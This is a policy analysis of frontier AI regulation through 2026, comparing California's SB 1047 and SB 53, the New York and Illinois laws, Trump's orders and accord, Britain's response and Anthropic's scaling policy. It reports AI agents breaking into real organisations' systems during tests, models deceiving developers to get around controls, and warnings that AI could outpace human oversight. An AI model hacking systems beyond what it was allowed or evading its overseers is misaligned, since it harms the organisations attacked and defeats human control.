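| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
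| Safety plan | Due before training; had to show how the developer would take reasonable care | Developer publishes its own framework and must follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to stop training and every copy it controlled | Dropped |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed; developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by then |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Dropped; developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
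| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Internal use | Risk assessment before any use beyond training and testing | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Cloud providers | Had to identify customers who could train a covered model, and be able to cut them off | Dropped |
| Oversight | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve new thresholds | Dropped; a state department recommends updates |
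| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | New protections only for employees who handle critical safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%, if a violation caused harm or imminent danger; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

The biggest concession was giving up the duty of care. SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a developer had been careful enough, even if the developer had followed its own plan. Under SB 53, a company can comply with its own framework and still release a dangerous model if the framework is lax. But SB 53 fixes the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, because California can now fine a large developer for breaking its published promises or misleading the public about them.

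SB 53's penalties are lower than SB 1047's but easier to incur. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the minimum SB 1047 covered, a first violation would have carried a penalty of up to $10 million, but only if there was harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a developer can owe up to $1 million just for failing to publish a required document.

The two bills also define a reportable incident differently, which matters more after the events of summer 2026. SB 1047 covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without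 injuring anyone, the incident might therefore not have to be reported under SB 53.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so it does not address that objection. He may have found its weaker duties easier to accept, and an expert report he had commissioned on frontier AI policy had since given him a basis for a law. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for both innovation and public safety. Newsom also called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

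### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to resemble California's law, and they removed the ban. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a little stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

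Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Pritzker said (Daily Herald). The bill had broad support from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 requires the annual audit that California had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains how it will work from January 2028. A large developer must hire an auditor with experience in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can limit this to its own premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish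 a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which is easier to establish than whether its model is safe. An audit could still catch a company that has a good framework but ignores it. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors because accounting firms lack the technical knowledge, and many AI safety researchers have no auditing experience or are not independent enough.

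Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model. Because they share thresholds and most definitions, a company can largely comply with all three through one programme. This weakens the industry's complaint about 50 different regimes, at least for frontier models. As of December 2026, only California's law has taken effect, and Congress could still override parts of all three.

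### Allies with other priorities

The coalition that defeated the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 included people with little interest in catastrophic risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who helped stop it, was known for her work on children's online safety. When she ran for governor, Public First Action, an advocacy group that wants AI safeguards, advertised that record, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. An affiliated committee praised another Republican, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, for supporting chip export controls. The group's network also had a committee for Democrats, called Jobs and Democracy.

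This sort of coalition is better at blocking a law than at writing one. Parents' groups, trade unions and state legislators could all oppose a moratorium that threatened their plans, but they don't necessarily want the same rules for developers. In Illinois, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required both child-protection plans for chatbots and safety plans for frontier models. The state instead adopted SB 315, which focuses on catastrophic risk.

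### Paying for elections

Advocates also began to fund candidates, largely in response to Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Public First Action planned to back 30 to 50 state and federal candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the use of the first donation in federal elections, though much of the press had assumed it would pay for election advertising. The company's July announcement said that neither donation could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

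The election money therefore had to come from elsewhere. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), and Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in a single quarter (Hindustan Times, *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*). Several other named donors gave directly to the network's super PACs, including Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000 (Transformer, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*). But at least $5.5 million more came through Public First Action from anonymous donors it does not have to name, which is awkward because the group's top demand of AI companies is transparency.

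The network's most expensive race was the New York primary of Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. The network started with $450,000 in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), and eventually spent $15 million, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Bores lost in June, but his defeat brought in donations. By the end of that month, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after his own employees protested, NDTV Profit reported.

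Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won in November, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. The network gave Wiener's supporters $3 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but some were unreliable allies. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

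David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would protect its business. JD Vance had made a similar accusation about incumbents when he spoke in Paris. But the heaviest duties in the state laws that advocates won fall on large developers such as Anthropic.

### Asking for more

Some advocates turned instead to public campaigning, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that had spent two decades on technical research. In September 2025 its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose or inspect the goals that AI systems acquire in training, and that a system far more capable than people could pursue those goals at humanity's expense, leaving no second chance to correct the mistake. They want an international halt to advanced AI development. That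 same month, protesters held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and more than 100,000 other people.

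These campaigners had a serious argument that accommodation had failed. After two years of summits, institutes and voluntary commitments, American developers could still release whatever they chose, even under SB 53. If the danger is a system nobody can control, publishing a risk assessment does little to reduce it. The campaigners could also cite polls in which majorities favoured stronger measures than the moderates asked for.

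No government has adopted the ban. It would need a workable definition of superintelligence and a way to check that other countries were complying, and a three-line statement provides neither. The campaigns may have helped by drawing attention to the issue and making smaller demands look moderate, but their effect is hard to measure because public concern rose in 2026 at the same time as AI-related hacks and local fights over data centres.

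In July 2026, employees of AI laboratories addressed the speed of AI development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can pressure a company in ways outside campaigners can't, as Brockman's cancelled donation showed that summer.

By then the moderates had also changed their position. Anthropic, which had supported the state transparency laws, wrote in its July announcement that "transparency alone is insufficient". It wanted governments to be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, a power close to the one California had given up to pass SB 53.

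### What produced law, and at what price

Of these changes, only the combination of working in the states and asking for transparency has put new duties on American frontier developers. The coalition against preemption protected the states' ability to impose them. If Congress had passed the moratorium in July 2025, it would probably have blocked SB 53 before Newsom could sign it. Campaign money came too late to influence the California and New York laws, and its first real test will be the new Congress. Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. The security argument helped preserve federal testing but produced no binding duty.

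Some critics think the new strategy also did harm. If advocates tell Washington that AI will decide the balance of power, officials may conclude that America should build it faster. They could draw that conclusion from Anthropic's July announcement, in which the company asks for a power to block dangerous models while warning that America's lead is "tenuous". Khlaaf has a related fear, that scrutiny in the name of security will be superficial.

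Advocates did not start the race with China, since Biden was already restricting chip exports there in 2022 and companies had commercial reasons to compete. But their choice of argument probably affected which of their proposals succeeded. The White House's action plan included the ones that would hold back rivals or protect American technology, and left out any that would slow an American developer. A company well ahead of its Chinese rivals could delay a release to do safety work, but no American law requires it to.

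## Why did governments return to frontier AI risk in 2026?

In February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was glad that discussion had moved on from the very long-term risks raised at the Bletchley summit. By October he was telling frontier developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Donald Trump's administration also changed its tone, but less sharply. Between February and October, AI models had become much better at breaking into computers, and some had broken into real organisations' systems while their developers were testing them.

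### Claude Mythos and the summer's break-ins

The first alarm came in April, when the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found it far more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). AISI itself reported that the model continued an existing trend on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, but was a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The second result is more worrying because real intrusions usually take many steps.

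British ministers warned business leaders in an open letter that month. Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to raise their basic level of security.

By the summer, AI models had harmed real organisations. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

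In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers what the Hugging Face incident meant for British rules, whether the existing requirements for reporting such incidents were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still enough. The committee also raised a concern about Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and had taken a global lobbying role.

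### Trump's order of 2 June

The US government acted before these break-ins became public. In May, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering vetting rules for AI models, similar in some ways to AISI's approach. Some officials had compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US medicines regulator.

The White House planned to sign an AI executive order in late May and invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. It cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks campaigned against the order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

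He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change Lennett found was that the government could have a model for up to 30 days before other outsiders, down from up to 90 in the draft. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing. The executives were therefore fighting a scheme they could have declined to join, which suggests they expected it to become hard to refuse.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the scheme. They first had to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. These partners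 are supposed to use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days are a maximum and end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence.

Compared with the order Trump had revoked, it asks much less of developers:

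| Subject | Biden's order 14110, October 2023 | Trump's order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Compulsory reports | Voluntary cooperation |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ with mainly biological data | Above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| Dangers that define a covered model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evading human control | Cyberattacks |
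| What the developer provides | Training plans, security measures, ownership of the weights, results of red-teaming | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Large computing clusters | Owners report location and computing power | No duty |
| Foreign cloud customers | Commerce Department to propose reporting rules | No equivalent |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Stricter rules later | Officials to recommend ways of regulating models that could help make weapons | The order cannot serve as authority for licensing |
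| Civil rights | Instructions to agencies on housing, justice and health | No equivalent |

Like CAISI's agreements, Trump's order lets officials test a model themselves. Its threshold also depends on what a model can do, so a developer can't escape it by training more efficiently. But the order covers only hacking. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. The threshold is also classified, so outsiders can't judge whether the NSA has set it sensibly.

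Trump named no model or incident in the order. He wrote only that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". The link to Mythos is therefore an inference, though the timing and the order's emphasis on cyber defence support it.

Lawyers disagreed about how new the executive order's approach was. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) calls it a notable shift for an administration that had preferred to be nearly hands-off. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes it as continuous with the voluntary commitments that Biden got from developers in 2023, and says the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

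Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected from the other side, calling it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and its "fiction of 'voluntarism'". Both have a point, because a developer may legally refuse but may find that difficult if it wants government contracts. The June order also didn't require developers to accept the White House's reported September request about AISI's access.

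The administration was still enthusiastic about AI adoption. Within a week of the order, President Trump issued a memo pushing national security agencies to move faster on AI, while telling them to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

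After the summer's incidents, Trump turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor assesses both, and a board committee receives the reports.

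The auditor and the board committee go beyond what companies promised at Seoul in 2024. But the four layers omit the strongest part of the Seoul commitments, a threshold at which a company must stop. Trump described the approach as self-policing. The accord says only that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time".

In one passage, the White House asked companies to prevent their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. This marked a change in the administration's thinking, because its action plan had not asked developers to guard against their models' own behaviour. The summer's break-ins are the most likely reason for the change.

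The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks may create antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The antitrust risk is an argument for legislation that even the companies might accept, since competitors who obey the same law aren't colluding.

A separate order that day directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. It gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition but placed no requirements on developers. In one poll, 53% of respondents preferred the old term and 9% preferred the new one.

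On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. RedState, a conservative outlet that supports Trump, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the group adopted a charter at its first meeting and asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

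The reported charter also covers whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If Trump adopted that idea and Congress agreed, frontier developers would have their first federal reporting requirement since January 2025. The consequences of excessive regulation are also in the charter. JD Vance is a member of the force, and Sacks, who had helped to stop the May draft, is an outside participant.

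Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and her fellow House Democrat Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise. It is too early to know whether it was, because the force has not yet reported.

The Justice Department announced its own task force, with a narrower focus, on 5 November. Its memorandum concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, and promises to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new task force also absorbs the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which Trump created to challenge state AI laws, so the same officials will coordinate prosecutions for harmful uses of AI and lawsuits against states that try to regulate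 it.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and a clear House majority on 3 November, according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

The journalist Casey Newton saw the Democrats' midterm victory as a mandate to restrain AI companies. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), he noted that voters had approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, but he also attributed the Republican defeat to prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* also emphasises the war and the cost of living. The result gives Democrats the power to regulate frontier models, but it is weak evidence that voters elected them to do so.

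That power begins with investigations. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Such requests will be harder to ignore from January, when Democrats will control the committees and can issue subpoenas.

Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a separate bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Breaking into another company's computers seems to qualify, so her bill fits the events of July more closely than most existing state laws do.

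Passing any of this will be hard. With 54 senators, Democrats need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump can still veto what passes. Democrats also disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer nonetheless predicted that a frontier AI bill would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it. His signature is conceivable because he signed the June order and the accord, but neither required companies to do anything.

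### From Mythos to the "Manchester Compact"

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. His government did not immediately promise a new law, and its AI update of 7 September listed no bill for frontier developers. That month, he acknowledged "risks to national security" in the House of Commons when asked about Anthropic withholding its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The expert in the title is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

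The measures of 12 October were more concrete. Two pilot projects had used frontier AI to help find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers extended the programme. AISI and the NCSC began planning for a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers also said they would look at ways to report near misses, and at whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, could better protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight.

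In the last week of November, an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers. His office said more cautiously that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may reflect closer attention, because it is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI.

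On 30 November Burnham took the warning to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He had asked AISI to publish *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a briefing from the institute's two directors. Their central conclusion was that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They said they remained "highly uncertain" about this.

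Their argument starts with AI companies using AI to build the next generation of models. If models produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other models do some of the checking. Mistakes that those models miss can then affect later systems. This could happen well before any laboratory fully automates its research. The end point would be "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop more powerful successors without human involvement.

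The directors drew on figures from the developers, which the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia summarised. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as doing most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing agents whose daily work equalled almost six eight-hour days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices outside customers pay, the agents cost about twice as much as the researchers' salaries.

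These numbers measure how heavily the companies use AI and how much they spend on agents, not scientific progress. The directors conceded that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. AISI's own tests, which are more independent, had found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months, then in less than five months by February, with still faster improvement afterwards. These results support the claim of rapid progress in hacking, but not necessarily in AI research.

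The letter also exposed a weakness in pre-deployment testing. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so a government that examines a model shortly before launch may be too late. AISI plans to propose standards, also voluntary, for monitoring models, disclosing how far research is automated, and managing risk.

Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham admitted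 that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

### How much of the turn did this reverse?

The change is clearest in what governments said. In 2025 British ministers mentioned loss of control mainly in a letter and a written statement, but in November 2026 the prime minister made it his main subject. The White House moved from a short warning in its action plan to a presidential order, and then to an accord that covers what models do on their own.

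The rules changed much less. At the start of December 2026, neither national government requires a frontier developer to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. Britain's cyber bill will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, and will also cover data centres and managed IT providers. Those duties fall mostly on organisations that might be attacked, and they don't oblige a developer to make its model safer. The bill apparently doesn't cover government services. After the attack on the pensions ministry, Burnham offered an amendment that commits only to a review of whether to include them.

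Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This would be close to the bill Labour promised in 2024. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but a minister had used almost the same words in July.

Britain went further than the United States in funding and institutional changes. The Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It isn't clear how much will reach AISI, but even a fifth would exceed the institute's annual budget. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. In his June order, Trump provided no new money and told the budget office to look for existing grant money. He gave the NSA and the Treasury leading roles, but CAISI lost staff to the White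 House.

Neither Britain nor the United States dropped the opportunity agenda. Burnham's committee is supposed to "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as manage its dangers, and Trump gave his task force the job of keeping America in the lead. Both governments added frontier security to a policy of growth and made no change to their work on bias. The EU had less to reverse because it had kept its frontier rules. But the Commission was still negotiating for access to the newest models a month after AISI had published its tests of Mythos.

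### Why London went further

Part of the explanation is who advised each leader. Burnham could ask a well-staffed institute in his own government for a frank assessment and publish it the next day. CAISI was short of money and had no permanent director, so it could hardly do the same for Trump. Trump heard more from the industry, and the May draft shows how quickly a few executives could change his plans.

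The two men also had different records to defend. Trump had revoked Biden's safety order and had argued for almost two years that rules would help China. Burnham had inherited Labour's delays and could change direction without admitting a mistake. The attack on the pensions ministry then gave him a domestic reason to act, although his government had announced its first measures six weeks earlier.

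Britain also has much less to lose than the United States from an agreement that slows frontier development. Google DeepMind is based in London, but most of the leading developers and their data centres are American. This makes it easier for Burnham to ask for strict principles, but it also reduces his chances of getting them. His compact needs the support of the White House, whose science adviser rejected global governance of AI in February, and the companies he wants to check can keep their newest models in the United States.

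## Did the turn change the risk of an AI catastrophe?

No AI system has yet killed large numbers of people or permanently escaped human control. This is only weak evidence that the turn from safety to opportunity was harmless, because even if governments had doubled a small risk, two years would probably pass without a disaster. It would be more useful to compare the current risk with what it would have been if the policies of late 2024 had continued, but nobody can observe that alternative.

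In a world without the turn, Joe Biden's executive order 14110 stays in force, and the Commerce Department finishes its rule on quarterly reports. The US AI Safety Institute keeps its original remit and leadership, and the White House still supports international work on frontier risk. The EU's duties for frontier models are unchanged. The effect on Labour's AI bill is less clear, because ministers might have delayed it anyway. Frontier models still don't need a licence, since no government had adopted that requirement.

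### What governments know about training

Biden's order gave Washington early notice of large training runs, and so months to ask questions and prepare. The events of autumn 2026 suggest that losing this notice mattered.

In November METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October and were already speeding up the company's work. Outsiders learned these details because Anthropic had invited METR in. In *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, carried by NDTV, the Associated Press noted that most information about AI's risks comes from companies that Donald Trump's administration has encouraged to police themselves.

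Under Biden's order, Anthropic would have had to report these models if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is likely for the best models of 2026. But the order didn't require developers to report how much of their research was done by AI, which METR investigated. California's SB 53 also replaces some of the lost information, because it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The loss of federal reporting probably raised the risk of a catastrophe, though how much depends on what officials would have done with the reports.

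### Tests before release

American testing was voluntary before the turn and still is, but who tests and what happens to the results have changed. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that in November 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results. The model solved 90% of cyber tasks at a non-expert level and 36% at apprentice level, and it gave some answers its safeguards should have blocked.

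If the 2024 policies had continued, there would probably have been more reports like that one. Instead, CAISI turned mainly to Chinese models and then stopped publishing, and the White House reportedly asked companies to let it test new models before sharing them with Britain. But the number of companies with CAISI agreements grew from two to five, and Trump's order of June 2026 added a classified test of cyber ability. On balance, the turn could have raised or lowered the risk from cyberattacks, but it probably raised the risks from biological weapons and loss of control, which the June order doesn't cover.

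Even OpenAI wanted stricter testing than the White House did. On the day Trump signed the order, the company called for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article added that such tests would favour large, rich developers. OpenAI's request is evidence that a leading company could cope with compulsory tests, but not that a small one could.

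### Anthropic's pause pledge

Governments can also influence what companies promise, because a company gives up less by promising to stop if it expects the law to stop its rivals too.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the protections required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it couldn't meet them.

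The company removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. It did blame politics, but only in part. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high either.
- There was an "anti-regulatory political climate", and safety had made little progress at the federal level.
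- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

In other statements, the company emphasized competition more. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

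Most of these pressures would have existed under Biden's policies too, since testing methods would have been no better and competition no less intense. Anthropic had also begun loosening its promises before the turn. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a level-three model without fully defining level four. A spokesperson pointed to a revision of the commitments made in October 2024, the month before Trump's election.

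Politics still mattered, because the original policy relied on governments stepping in once the safeguards became too demanding for one company. When that looked unlikely, Anthropic had less reason to keep a pledge that might force it to stop while its competitors continued. Anthropic might well have weakened the pledge anyway, but perhaps later or by less.

In a filing on 10 November 2026, before its stock market flotation, Anthropic said it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capabilities progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. If the old pledge had still been in force and had covered this threshold, Anthropic would have had to put the required protections in place or stop.

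The new policy relies on public disclosure instead. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and grades its own progress on the safety goals it sets. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Outsiders can also check the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because a survey of model use had too small a sample. But a bad review doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

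The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw a wider harm, asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, so anyone relying on a particular clause has to keep checking that it is still there.

### The speed of the race

Faster AI progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. Progress did speed up around the time governments changed course, but the timing alone doesn't show that the policy change caused it.

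Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Epoch AI found that growth in this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

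Both changes came before Trump took office, while Biden's order was in force, so revoking the order can't have caused them. The more likely cause is that developers began training reasoning models that year and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible trends to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

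The trend then continued. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that the best model METR had tested by the end of 2024 could handle 41-minute tasks, and that this had risen to 2 hours 53 minutes by mid-December 2025. The steady trend doesn't show that policy made no difference, because nobody knows how fast models would have improved under other policies. Stricter rules might have slowed progress, and an early accident might have slowed it further.

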